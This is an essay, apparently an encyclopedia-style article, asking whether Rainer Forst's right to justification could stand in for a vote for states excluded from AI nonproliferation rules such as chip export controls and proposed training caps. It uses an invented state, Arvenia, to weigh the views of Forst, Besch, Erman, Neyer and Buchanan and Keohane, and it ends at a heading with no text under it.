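# The right to justification as an alternative to a vote for states excluded from AI rules

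## What AI nonproliferation is and what a say in it could mean

AI nonproliferation is policy that limits which states or groups may build or obtain frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time) or the chips these models need. The term comes from nuclear weapons policy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their bombs and the other members promised not to build any. Some AI nonproliferation policies target terrorists, and governments largely agree on those. Others limit whole countries, most of which had no vote on them. An excluded state is a country that had no vote in making an AI rule that constrains it.

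Excluded states can object that nobody consulted them about the rules. One reply is that the rule-makers owe them good reasons, which is not the same as owing them a vote. The German political philosopher Rainer Forst (2014) argues in *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification* that the basic question of justice is "not what you have but how you are treated". On his account, anyone subject to a norm or to power has a right to justification, which is a claim to receive reasons they could not reasonably reject. Whether this right could replace a vote depends partly on what the AI rules restrict and partly on what an excluded state would gain from a vote.

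### What the rules restrict

Most existing law on AI nonproliferation is about chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that people in AI governance typically use "non-proliferation" to refer to controls on chips, particularly export controls. This seems to be because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers, so a government with power over those suppliers can control AI in a way it could never control ideas or software.

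The newest example is a rule on advanced chips issued in November 2026 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency. According to Morrison Foerster's note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a US licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian firm therefore needs a US licence to sell its chips to another Malaysian firm. The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions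 by renting chips in third countries.

The affected governments responded once the rule was public. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Ang (2026) reported for *Fortune* that Singapore was going over the details with US authorities, Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the likely impact, and a Thai vice-minister called the country "prepared" and promised closer scrutiny of data centres. A chip rule affects an outside state through that state's suppliers, who stop delivering or deliver on conditions, regardless of what its own law permits.

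Chip controls could also become a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. A state could stay out, but it would then go without the chips.

Rules on training runs would limit how much computation anyone may use to create a new model. No such treaty is in force, though researchers have worked some out in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup>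 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on a chip) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and that limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover training at a scale that companies had already passed by 2025. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices), a limit that a well-funded university department could reach.

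Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to extend to all countries, because a deal between only the United States and China would let whoever is next in AI development take the lead. They propose that an Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, govern the agreement. Other powerful states might join later, but the agreement is more flexible when fewer parties are needed to change it. A country could therefore sign, accept inspectors and still have no vote on where the limits are set.

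Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a wider group, with the NATO states and China signing a training cap, and expects them to press everyone else to join because the important risks threaten all of humanity. Finke takes sovereignty seriously as a design problem, but the concern is for the signatories, which will want a way out if their view of the risks changes. Non-signatories appear mostly as a hazard. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal because signatories would need time to stay ahead of a non-signatory that suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. A training cap affects non-signatories through pressure from the signatories. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, that pressure starts with export controls and sanctions and could extend to disrupting a state's AI projects.

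Other rules restrict access to finished models, keeping a country's people from using what others have built while leaving the country free to build its own. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), export controls were first used for this purpose in June 2026, when a US directive barred foreign nationals from two models made by the American developer Anthropic. The directive lasted less than three weeks. Access rules affect an outside state through its users, who lose a tool that their work may already depend on.

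### Four things an excluded state might claim

"A say" can mean quite different things, which an invented rule helps to distinguish. Suppose four chip-making states ban data centres outside their borders from holding more than 10,000 advanced chips. Their stated reason is that a bigger centre could be used to train a model able to design a deadly virus. They did not consult a fifth state, Arvenia, which is halfway through building a 15,000-chip centre to forecast weather and crop disease for its farmers.

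Arvenia might claim that no rule can apply to it without its consent, which is roughly how treaties work in international law. Arvenia could then block the rule for itself, alone and without giving any argument, but not for anyone else. This is probably the strongest claim on paper, but the four states do not need Arvenia's agreement to keep their own chips at home, so Arvenia can refuse the limit and still end up with an empty building. Arvenia may also be pressured into consenting. Scher and colleagues expect a US–Chinese coalition to attract nearly all other states, "even if some are reluctant", by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and holding economic sanctions in reserve. A government's signature on those terms is poor evidence that it thinks the rule is fair.

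Or Arvenia might claim a vote. Say 101 states decide by simple majority. Arvenia can now stop the rule for everybody, but only if fifty others vote against it too. It can also propose a higher limit, or trade its support on some other question for help on this one. What it cannot do is win alone, however good its case. If it loses, the rule binds it, and the majority need not explain anything. (Nor need Arvenia. It may vote no because of its farmers or because it dislikes one of the four.)

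A hearing with power to challenge gives a state what political theorists call contestation, the chance to challenge a decision before a body that must answer and can change it. Arvenia goes before a panel, argues that crop forecasting has nothing to do with viruses, and offers to let inspectors check what its chips are running. The panel might raise the limit, make an exception for inspected centres, or send the rule back to the four. Arvenia can't get rid of the rule just because it dislikes it, but it can win something on its own, which no single voter in a body of 101 can count on. How much this helps Arvenia depends on who sits on the panel, how long it takes, and whether the four obey it.

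The American chip rule of November 2026 has a procedure a little like this. Morrison Foerster notes that anyone may comment for 60 days, until January 19, 2027. The rule had already taken effect when that period began, and the comments go to the bureau that issued it. Singapore may well get something changed by commenting, but that gives it less than a hearing before a body that must answer.

Finally, Arvenia might claim reasons that it could accept. In the thinnest version, the four states send a document explaining why they chose 10,000. Arvenia can then plan around the limit, look for mistakes in the figures and embarrass the four in public if it finds any, but receiving the document does not itself stop or change the rule. In a more demanding version, the reasons must be good ones from Arvenia's point of view. The four might meet this standard by saying that an engineered virus would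 kill Arvenia's people as well as their own. They would not meet it by saying that their companies would lose customers, because Arvenia has no reason to give up its forecasts to protect someone else's sales. If that is their only honest reason, the rule has no legitimate claim to Arvenia's obedience. Whether Arvenia can do anything with that conclusion depends on who judges the reasons. If the four states judge their own, Arvenia again only learns why they chose the limit.

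Ranking the four claims from strong to weak is not enough to compare them. A hearing may give Arvenia a lot of power over the part of the rule that hurts it, while a vote gives it a tiny share of power over the whole rule. The claims can also go together, since a hearing would be of little use if nobody had to give reasons.

States can also get their way without any of these if they have something the rule-makers want. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers for chips and added controls on certain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In May 2025, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster. The protests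 may have helped, but protest helps most when it comes from a valued ally or a large customer, and it leaves a small, poor state with nothing it can claim as a right.

### Who should have a say, and in what

Democratic theory has two well-known answers to the question of who should take part in a decision. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone governed by a rule should have a say in making it. The two principles include much the same people within a settled country, but they include different people across borders, because a decision can greatly affect people it does not govern.

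For AI, the all-affected principle covers nearly everyone. If frontier AI could kill people anywhere on earth, as those who want training caps believe, then everyone has an interest in whether states limit it and whether companies build it. The principle would therefore give Arvenia a say in what the four chip-making states do at home, as well as in the limit on its own data centre. The all-subjected principle is narrower. It plainly covers the Malaysian firm that needs a US licence to sell to its neighbour. It applies less clearly to a country that no treaty binds but whose suppliers have all agreed to stop selling to it.

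*The boundaries of transnational democracy*, an article in the *Review of International Studies*, argues against the all-affected principle. What counts as being affected is itself a political question, because any answer relies on a disputable theory of people's interests. Drawing the boundary also affects people, so the principle cannot settle who should draw it. And applying it would require either a new electorate for every issue or a world in which no community's politics affected its neighbours. The article considers three replacements, one of which is to include everyone who is subject to the law. Its example of wrongful exclusion is a colonial power that imposes a legal system on a colony. Export controls govern chips rather than people's whole lives, but they similarly subject excluded states to laws made by others. Whether the test is being affected or being subject to the law,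 AI rules constrain excluded states enough for the rule-makers to owe them something.

Both principles concern who gets a say but leave open what kind. The discourse principle of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas instead holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse. This roughly means a discussion open to all, in which anyone may object and people are swayed by arguments rather than threats or bribes.

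The word "could" matters because the test does not require actual consent. No state has to sign anything, and a government cannot defeat a good norm just by withholding its agreement. Majority support is not enough either. If 100 states favour the 10,000-chip limit and Arvenia has an objection that none of them can answer, the limit fails. The obvious worry is that the four chip-making states will only imagine this discussion and conclude that everyone would agree with them. The test therefore protects Arvenia only if it has a real forum in which to object.

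### Why a vote is hard to give

Nobody knows how to hold a worldwide vote, though it would be the natural remedy for exclusion from AI rules. No authority keeps a register of the world's voters, and there is no world parliament for them to elect. States could vote instead, as they do in the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote. But Nauru has about 12,000 people and India has more than 1.4 billion, so a citizen of Nauru would have over 100,000 times the weight of a citizen of India. If votes were weighted by population, the governments of India and China would together hold more than a third of them.

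Many governments have never won a free election. When one of them votes on a chip limit, it is far from clear that its people have had a say. Consent and hearings have the same problem, because governments sign the treaties and send the lawyers. Public reasons may have a slight advantage here, because a farmer in Arvenia can read and dispute them even if the farmer's own government does not want to hear objections.

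The states that hold the chips would also have to accept being outvoted by states that have none, and they have little obvious reason to. Those who think the danger is close will add that there is no time to build a world assembly first. Excluded states may still have a just claim to a vote, but they could wait a very long time to get one.

Powerful states give up much less by offering excluded states reasons than by offering them votes. Excluded states might therefore be able to get reasons, but they might also suspect that these are a consolation prize. Is a claim to reasons a real alternative to a vote, and do the reasons that governments and researchers have given for AI rules satisfy that claim?

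## Forst's right to justification

Forst starts from the ordinary fact that people explain themselves, ask others to explain themselves, and feel wronged when they get no answer. In *The Right to Justification* (2012), a collection of essays that covers the whole theory, Forst calls human beings "justificatory beings". They can give reasons for what they believe and do, and in some situations they see this as a duty and expect the same of others.

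People's ability to give reasons does not show that they owe any, so Forst next considers what someone claims in laying down a norm. A man who gives up meat for his own sake needs a reason that satisfies him, and a religious community that fasts needs reasons its members share. But if either declares that nobody may eat meat, they claim to bind people who share none of their values, and they can justify that claim only with reasons that hold for those people too. Forst's general principle is that a claim needs the kind of justification it implies. Someone who asserts a moral norm implies that each person may demand obedience to it from every other, and that it binds everyone. The reasons for it must therefore be reciprocal (hold between any two people) and general (hold for all).

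The last step turns this principle into a right by drawing on Kant's idea that people are ends in themselves and not merely means for others to use. Someone who imposes a norm on people without caring whether it could be justified to them treats them as objects to manage. Respecting them means accepting that they may demand reasons, and that whoever imposes the norm has a duty to give good ones. In politics the right covers every law, institution and economic arrangement that people live under and that political action could change. When people are ruled without such justification, or without the means to demand it, Forst calls this domination.

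Besch, in *On the Right to Justification and Discursive Respect*, finds much of this attractive but argues that people can reasonably dispute it. Forst assumes that a norm is valid because the people it affects could accept it. Someone might think instead that some things are wrong whether or not anyone could accept that they are. If that view is reasonable, the right to justification binds only those who already think it good to give other people this kind of standing.

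Forst gives a partial answer when he discusses governments that reject human rights as a foreign import. Their complaint makes sense only if outsiders may not impose norms on a people without reasons that the people could accept, so it already relies on the right to justification. This argument would not persuade a ruler who is willing both to impose norms on others and to have others impose norms on him. But there can't be many such rulers, and a government that would protest if others imposed norms on it has no good way to deny the right to anyone else.

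### Two tests and a veto

Seven households share a building with thin walls. Five of them want to ban noise between ten at night and seven in the morning. The other two are a drummer and a nurse who works nights and sleeps during the day.

The first test is reciprocity, which has two parts. Reciprocity of contents means that nobody may claim something for themselves and refuse the same thing to others. The five households claim undisturbed sleep, yet their rule would still let them drill and practise the piano at noon, when the nurse is in bed. The rule fails because it denies her what they claim for themselves. It might pass if it also kept the rooms next to hers quiet for part of the day.

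Reciprocity of reasons means that people may not simply assume that others share their values, interests or convictions, nor appeal to a higher truth that others do not accept. Suppose a neighbour wants silence all day on Sunday because God commanded rest. She would follow the rule herself, so she isn't claiming anything she denies to others, but she wrongly takes for granted a religion that half the building does not follow. She could argue instead that everyone needs a day of rest, but she would then have to explain why it must be Sunday and why piano practice spoils it.

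The other test, generality, requires that everyone relevantly affected can share the reasons and that nobody leaves out any affected person's objections. If the nurse rents her flat and only owners can attend the building's meetings, the rule fails this test even when the owners guess her objection correctly, because she has had no chance to make it.

Together, the tests give each person a qualified veto, an objection that blocks a norm only if the objection itself passes reciprocity and generality. The nurse's objection qualifies because she asks only for what her neighbours ask for. The drummer objects to quiet hours because he likes to practise at midnight, and his objection does not qualify. If he also expects silence before his own early shifts, he fails reciprocity of contents. If he sleeps through anything and would let the whole building drum all night, he is consistent, but he assumes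 that the others mind noise as little as he does. The rule can therefore stand even if he never agrees to it.

This is why dissent alone does not defeat a norm. Forst expects people to keep disagreeing about moral questions, and he wants to tell better reasons from worse ones when they do. If the reasons for a norm pass the tests and the reasons against it fail them, one may conclude that the norm is justified, but only tentatively, because someone may still raise a better objection.

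Forst does not allow one person, however clever, to run the tests alone and announce the result. Only the people affected can justify the rules they live under, and Forst adds in his 2014 essay that their assent has to come through institutions and cannot be merely imagined. Similarly, a judge cannot skip a trial because he thinks he knows what the defendant would say, even though a proper trial can still reach the wrong verdict.

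### Can anyone tell whether a reason passes?

Besch (2020) makes the sharpest criticism of these tests in *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons*, and it concerns the word "reasonably". Forst cannot mean that a norm needs reasons that everybody would accept given the views they actually hold. Besch's example is a ban on rape within marriage. Some husbands believe that they are entitled to force their wives to have sex and so could not accept the ban, which would therefore fail. A rule permitting marital rape would also fail, because other people could not accept it. If every norm needed actual acceptance, hardly any contested norm would pass.

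So the test has to be, as Forst says, that nobody could *reasonably* reject the reasons. But he defines "reasonably" as "reciprocally and generally", which is what the test was meant to establish. The neighbours' reason for quiet hours, that people need sleep, is a good one if nobody can reasonably reject it. The drummer rejects it. To decide whether his rejection is reasonable, we have to ask whether anybody can reasonably reject the reason he gives, then whether the grounds for that second rejection are reasonable, and so on without ever reaching a verdict. Besch accepts that verdicts may be provisional, but he objects that people could not identify a justified norm even in principle, and he thinks nobody can have a duty to meet a standard like that.

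Besch also considers adding to the test to stop the regress, for instance by stipulating that reasonable people hold liberal values. But the addition would itself need to be justified. Judging it by the original test brings the regress back, and judging it by the enlarged test is too easy, since religious fundamentalists could define reasonable people as those who put the true doctrine first, and their test would also pass by its own standard.

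The best answer is probably that reciprocity and generality already have enough content to stop the regress in many cases. Forst's criteria are more specific than a demand for reasonable reasons. Under them, people may not claim what they deny to others, project their own values onto others, or leave out anyone's objections. The violent husband claims control over his own body but denies it to his wife, and we can see this without examining an endless series of further reasons. Besch treats reciprocity of contents as unproblematic and argues only against reciprocity of reasons, so his argument leaves intact the part of the test that applies most directly to his own example.

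The husband might reply that he claims only a husband's privilege and would grant it to every other husband. Answering him does require reciprocity of reasons, because he is assuming that his wife shares his idea of marriage. It seems possible to recognize this assumption, too, without a regress.

But this answer works less well when both sides have respectable reasons. Suppose the drummer is a professional who has to practise four hours a day to keep his job, and the nurse has to sleep. Neither claims a privilege or assumes that the other shares some private creed. The tests require them to listen to each other and rule out many bad arguments, but they don't settle whether he should stop at noon or at two. Besch proposes deciding first, on separate moral grounds, how much influence each person ought to have over the outcome. If the standard for a reasonable objection is very high, ordinary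 people can almost never block anything, and if it is very low, they will block everything and nothing will be settled. Besch is right that Forst does not say how high the standard should be. This matters a good deal for an excluded state, because whoever sets the standard largely decides how often the state can win.

### Why power comes first

Forst thinks philosophers have too often pictured justice as a mother cutting a cake. They argue about whether the slices should be equal or the hungriest child should get more, and forget to ask who baked the cake and how the mother got the authority to divide it. He considers power the first question of justice because whoever has it decides all the other questions.

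By power he means the ability to demand justifications, to give them, and to challenge false ones, with some effect on what happens. A dictatorship might feed and educate its people better than a poor democracy. Forst grants that this would be better by some standards but denies that it would be more just. He also distinguishes hunger after a natural disaster from hunger after exploitation. The victims need help in both cases, but in the second they also have a complaint of injustice against someone, and charity alone does not address that complaint.

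In the invented case of Arvenia, the four chip-making states might offer free crop forecasts from their own machines. These could well be better than the forecasts Arvenia's own centre would have given its farmers. But the four would still decide alone what Arvenia may build, and they could switch the forecasts off. The offer might be a good reason to accept the limit, but only if Arvenia can say no, ask for guarantees and get an answer.

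Forst therefore divides justice into two stages. Fundamental justice requires a basic structure of justification, meaning standing institutions through which people can demand, give and challenge reasons as equals. Full justice requires a *justified* basic structure, meaning laws and economic arrangements that people have justified to each other through those institutions. In the apartment building, fundamental justice would be a meeting that both tenants and owners can attend, where the accounts are open to all and objections must be answered before any decision is final. Full justice would be whatever fair rules about noise, rubbish and repair bills the meeting produced.

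Within a country, the first stage includes personal liberty, rights of political participation, and the education and information people need to use those rights. It has to come first because people who cannot make themselves heard will get bad terms that then look like something they agreed to. Forst leaves much of the second stage open. Societies may reasonably run their schools or hospitals differently, and he does not think a philosopher should decide this for them.

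### Justice without a world state

Forst (2011), in *Transnational Justice and Democracy*, disagrees with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who holds that people owe justice only to those with whom they share strong political institutions. If Nagel is right, the argument so far might apply only inside a country. A government that stopped chips from reaching Arvenia might be acting harshly, but Arvenians could not accuse it of social injustice, because they do not belong to the same political community.

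Forst thinks institutions cannot be a condition for complaining about injustice, because they are the remedy for it. If a few strong families terrorise a valley that has no courts, the other families can already say that they are suffering an injustice and that the valley needs a court. Forst warns against mistaking the relations that call for justice for the institutions that bring it about. Justice, he says, "tracks" arbitrary rule and domination wherever they occur, whether within a state, between states, or through companies and markets that cross borders. The claim can therefore arise without a world state, and Forst leaves open the later question of whether there should ever be one.

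A government that can cut off another country's supply of advanced chips has power over that country with or without a treaty, and on Forst's view this entitles the country's people to ask for a justification. The government does not dominate them if its reasons are good and they have real means to challenge those reasons. It is somewhat unclear who may ask, because Forst sometimes writes of people affected by a norm and sometimes of people subject to it, and Besch notes that Forst says little about which effects count. The November 2026 chip rule would probably qualify on either reading. It is harder to say whether a farmer may ask for a justification when another country's AI policy makes bread slightly more expensive.

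Forst first set out what justice requires between countries in *Towards a critical theory of transnational justice* (2001), which later became a chapter of *The Right to Justification*. He objects to the term "interdependence" for the world economy, because it suggests a give and take that poor countries do not enjoy. Many of their people live under what he calls multiple domination. Their own rulers or warlords dominate them, and those rulers work with foreign governments, banks and companies, which in turn have power over the rulers. Women and children may also face domination within the family. Each layer helps to hold up the others. For example, a dictator who can sell his country's resources abroad and keep the money has less need of his people's support. Reforming one layer alone may therefore achieve little.

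Forst proposes minimal transnational justice to break the circle. People in such societies have a claim to the resources they need to set up a minimally justified democracy at home, including food, housing, medical care, basic education and information. They can also claim roughly equal standing for their country in the world's economic and political system. Citizens of societies that benefit from the present system owe them this as a matter of justice, not charity. In practice, states would need about equal influence in decision-making bodies strong enough to change how the world economy works, and powerful states would have to stop supporting dictators. Where a decision touches this minimum, the people in the weakest position have a qualified veto over it. As within a state, only discussions that start from this minimum could lead to full justice, which would cover matters like colonial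 history, natural resources and what people owe to future generations.

"Minimal" is an odd word for these requirements, because no existing body comes close to meeting them. Forst says that institutions such as the UN mostly reflect the balance of power after the Second World War, or who has money. An excluded state that asked for everything on his list would be asking for much more than a published explanation, and perhaps for more than it would get from one vote among 193 states.

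The 2011 paper is easier to use because it lets small gains count. For Forst, the first task is to build transnational structures in which those who rule have to answer those they rule. He calls a change democratic if it curbs domination even partly, for instance through effective contestation, though he thinks, against Philip Pettit, that people must help write the rules as well as challenge them. He sees an improvement whenever the privileged have to give up an advantage because others have exposed it as unjustified. A panel that could make the four chip-making states change their limit would therefore count as progress, even if the UN stayed as it is.

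### Who holds the right when a state speaks

The right to justification belongs to persons. Treaties, export licences and sanctions are mostly dealings between governments, and a government is not a person who can suffer disrespect. An excluded state can use the theory only if something connects governments to the persons who hold the right.

Kulaga (2019), in *The Legitimacy of Rules of Customary International Law*, makes the most direct attempt. Customary law is the unwritten law that forms when states generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires it. A rule can form without the agreement of every state and also binds states created later, although lawyers usually say that customary law binds states because they have consented to it. Kulaga argues that such rules can still be legitimate if they are reciprocal and general. A country that claims control of the sea near its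 coast must expect its neighbours to claim the same near theirs, so it has a motive to claim only what it would accept from them. And a rule becomes customary law only when all the major groups of states have accepted it in practice.

This seems right for coastlines, but it works less well where some states can never be in the other's position. A country that makes no chips cannot answer a chip export control with one of its own, so chip-making states have no such reason to limit their controls.

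Kulaga also finds a version of Forst's veto in existing law. A state that objects to a customary rule while the rule is forming, and keeps objecting, is not bound by it. This is only loosely similar to a qualified veto, because the persistent objector needs no good reason and wins an exemption for itself without blocking the rule.

New states cannot object to rules already in force. Kulaga defends this by arguing that the rules are reciprocal and general, so a newcomer's veto would fail the test of generality. But generality was supposed to prevent people from ignoring anyone's objections, and the law excludes these objections because of when they are made. A country that was a colony while others made the rules may have excellent reasons to reject one of them. Fouad Ammoun, a judge at the International Court of Justice, argued in 1969 that newly independent countries kept the right to reject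 such rules, which seems closer to Forst's view than the law Kulaga defends. States that come late to AI could be in a similar position if those that came early have already agreed among themselves what is normal.

Kulaga is more careful about who holds the right. States do not have the kind of moral autonomy that people have, so one cannot simply substitute states for persons in Forst's argument. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls states trustees for the people in their care. The political scientist Jürgen Neyer, writing about the European Union, treats them as guardians of their citizens' right to justification, a role they gain through elections. Kulaga points out that this does not explain why an undemocratic government should get the same treatment. Forst himself starts from individuals, who exercise their right mainly within their own country. Because outside domination can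 make this impossible, he argues, the right must also apply between states to protect the people inside them.

Suppose a general who has never held an election rules Arvenia. Can he, on behalf of his people, demand reasons for the chip limit?

Arvenians still have a right to reasons even though their government is bad. If the four chip-making states refused to explain themselves on the ground that the general represents nobody, Arvenians would have outside rulers, as well as the general, who owe them no answer. A qualified veto depends on the quality of the objection, not on the character of whoever makes it. If the general says that the limit will stop farmers from getting warnings of crop disease, his objection is as good as it would be from an elected president. If he wants the chips to track down dissidents, his objection is worthless, because he could not justify that use to the dissidents.

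The general has much less authority to accept a rule than to object to one. His objections can be checked against the interests of Arvenians, but his signature on an agreement may show only that somebody has offered him money or protection. Forst makes a related point about rulers who appeal to the integrity of their culture. These rulers are claiming that their people support the way they live, and they can no longer take that support for granted once some of those people begin to dissent. The general could not waive his people's right to reasons by announcing that Arvenia is satisfied.

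Using the ruler as a messenger is risky, because each international hearing makes him look more like a legitimate head of state, and Forst wants powerful countries to stop supporting rulers of this kind. According to Kulaga, Forst would give groups such as a country's opposition a limited part in making international rules. Kulaga replies that this is hard to reconcile with current law, and that private groups able to influence international rules may not speak for their fellow citizens either. For example, a rich Arvenian data-centre company could probably afford to send lawyers to the hearing, but a farmers' union might not.

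That is a reason to choose the other speakers carefully, but not to hear only the general. He may not want to admit that the harvests are failing, and if so, he will not pass on the farmers' objection. The four states could then meet many Arvenian diplomats without hearing from the people they owe reasons to.

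## Whether the right to justification can replace a vote

If the four chip-making states give Arvenia a fair hearing, and hear from both the general and the farmers' union, Arvenia still has no vote on the 10,000-chip limit. Some theorists think Arvenia may then have no complaint left, because outsiders are entitled to good reasons from a political community but not to an equal part in its decisions. Forst thinks people who live under a rule must be able to help write it. Both sides accept a right to justification but disagree about what it includes.

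### Votes for members, reasons for neighbours

The political theorist Eva Erman makes the best case for doing without a vote, in a chapter on the boundaries of democracy in Forst's 2014 volume, which also includes his reply. Before deciding who should take part in a democracy, Erman asks what makes a decision democratic, and she proposes two conditions. Political equality means that everyone relevantly affected has an equal right, and so an equal opportunity, to take part. Political bindingness means that enough people use this right and thereby bind themselves to the authority that rules them. If everybody had a vote and nobody ever cast one, people would have equal rights without ruling themselves. By contrast, nothing has gone wrong if everyone has a right to healthcare and nobody uses it because nobody falls ill.

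Decisions affect some people more than others, which is a problem for the all-affected principle. The principle seems to favour giving more influence to those with more at stake, which may be sensible but isn't political equality. Giving equal influence to everyone affected would be odd too, because someone barely affected would have a full say while someone just short of being affected would have none. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, finds a similar difficulty for the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who would have to call a law illegitimate if states with unequal stakes had equal votes on it. For example, a country with a half-built data centre has far more to lose from a chip limit than a country that never planned to build a data centre, but the two would have equal votes in a world assembly.

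Erman therefore proposes the equal influence principle. People who are subject to an authority's laws, decisions and rules "systematically and over time" should have an equal influence over its decisions and institutions, also systematically and over time. They exercise this influence through elections and public debate, and need not take part in every decision. The principle applies only where people have interdependent interests, a demanding condition that Erman takes from Christiano. Nearly all the fundamental interests of each member must be connected with nearly all those of every other member. A foreigner who has settled in a country may qualify, but a businessman on a long visit probably doesn't, even though he has to obey some local laws.

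People put up with losing votes partly because they may win later ones. Someone who loses on roads this year may win on schools the next, and will have to live with the neighbours under both decisions. People who share only one problem can't make up their losses this way.

Erman's example of people who share one problem is Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on the south coast of Sweden, very close to Denmark. Danes do not live under Swedish law, and most of their fundamental interests are not tied to those of Swedes, so they should not have an equal influence over Swedish democracy. But what Swedes decide about the plant affects fundamental interests of the Danes. The Danes should therefore have some say on this one issue, which for Erman means an institutional opportunity to require acceptable reasons for the decision.

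In a footnote, Erman sets two conditions for legitimate institutions in political settings generally, including those where democracy does not apply. First, basic rights, including political rights, must secure the fundamental interests of the people subject to the institution. Second, there must be channels, built on those rights, through which the people relevantly affected can demand acceptable reasons. So a Swedish government would fail her conditions if it ran a safe reactor but refused to discuss it with the Danes, or if it held a public meeting but then ran a dangerous reactor.

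Erman doesn't explain who judges the reasons. A Swedish minister might tell the Danes that the plant is cheap and that the wind usually blows away from Denmark. Erman's channel could be anything from a complaints office that records their protest to a court that can shut down the reactor.

### Institutions that no electorate controls

Erman would keep voting within countries and have people outside them be given reasons. The political scientist Jürgen Neyer applies a similar idea to the European Union, which makes law for people who already elect a parliament. In *Justice, Not Democracy* (2010), Neyer argues that critics judge the EU by a democratic standard that it has no fair chance of meeting. They worry mostly about the powers of its parliament, while Neyer wants them to look at inequalities of power and whatever prevents the EU from reaching outcomes it can justify. He says this change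 "does not lower the normative standard but corrects it".

His later book, *The Justification of Europe*, clarifies why he calls this a correction. Neyer (2012) sees the EU as supplementing its member states, not replacing them. Its role is to deal with external effects, the burdens that one country's decisions place on people elsewhere. If Denmark taxed imported beer more heavily than its own, German brewers would lose sales because of a Danish law. Danish voters might have chosen the tax in a fair election, so making Denmark more democratic would not help the Germans. They need somewhere they can make Denmark defend the tax with reasons that also hold for Germans. Neyer thinks the purpose of supranational politics is to foster this individual right to justification, and that the concepts of "state" and "democracy" are essentially useless for understanding the EU.

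Kjaer's *Why Justification* gives a less flattering explanation, that people turned to justification to make up for borders and democracy, which are missing or only partly available beyond the nation. Within a nation, borders settle whom a public power covers, and democracy allows its decisions to change with circumstances. If Kjaer is right, justification might still be the best standard to use, but its popularity doesn't show that it is better than democracy where democracy is possible.

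*Can Justice Dethrone Democracy in the European Union?* (2012), a reply to Neyer, argues that democracy remains essential because nobody can treat the justice of EU policy as beyond dispute. The beer tax is an easy case because it plainly favours Danes. It is much harder to say how large farm subsidies should be or how many hours a lorry driver should be allowed to work. A judge who answered such questions in the name of justice would probably be choosing between reasonable policies.

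*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, offers the most detailed standard for institutions without a world electorate. It discusses bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. The standard is meant to determine when such a body has the right to rule, so that people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set this standard lower than justice, because people disagree about what global justice requires and because refusing to support any institution until it is just would leave nobody able to make the world more just.

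They reject a global vote as the test because nobody could organise one and because no worldwide public is used to deciding things together. The consent of governments is not enough either. Some governments abuse the people they would be consenting for, and a weak country can hardly be said to join the WTO freely when staying out would harm it so much.

In place of a global vote, Buchanan and Keohane look for three qualities in an institution. Minimal moral acceptability means that it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not otherwise get, and that no feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do much better. Integrity means that its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and goals. Their example of a failure of integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food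 Program, which let Iraq sell oil under strict controls to pay for food. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN bodies responsible were accused of ignoring their own accountability rules. An institution need not have all three qualities in full, but its claim to rule gets stronger the more it has of them.

Outsiders will often find it hard to check any of this. Buchanan and Keohane therefore expect institutions to publish usable information, defend their more controversial policies in public and let critics respond in time. If an institution keeps refusing, outsiders may suspect that it is hiding serious faults, as a buyer would if the seller of a used car wouldn't let a mechanic look at it.

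The critics must also be able to dispute the institution's goals and whom it is accountable to. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. The training-cap treaty that Scher and colleagues propose could have the same fault, because its Executive Council might be fully accountable to the United States and China without ever having to respond to Arvenia.

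Besides requiring reasons, Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. Not every such state has to agree, but a training cap that most of the world's democracies steadily opposed would probably fail this standard, however well its makers explained it. Arvenia's consent doesn't count under this condition while the general is in charge.

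Arvenia would have to rely on outside critics, mainly campaign groups, experts and other organisations that watch the institution. These critics may monitor it well on human rights or the environment, where there are many of them. But Buchanan and Keohane do not require that everyone affected be able to take part, and there may be no organisation that cares about Arvenian crop disease. Their standard is also meant for institutions that several states share, so it would have to be extended to cover the November 2026 chip rule, which a single government issued.

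### Forst's case for co-authorship

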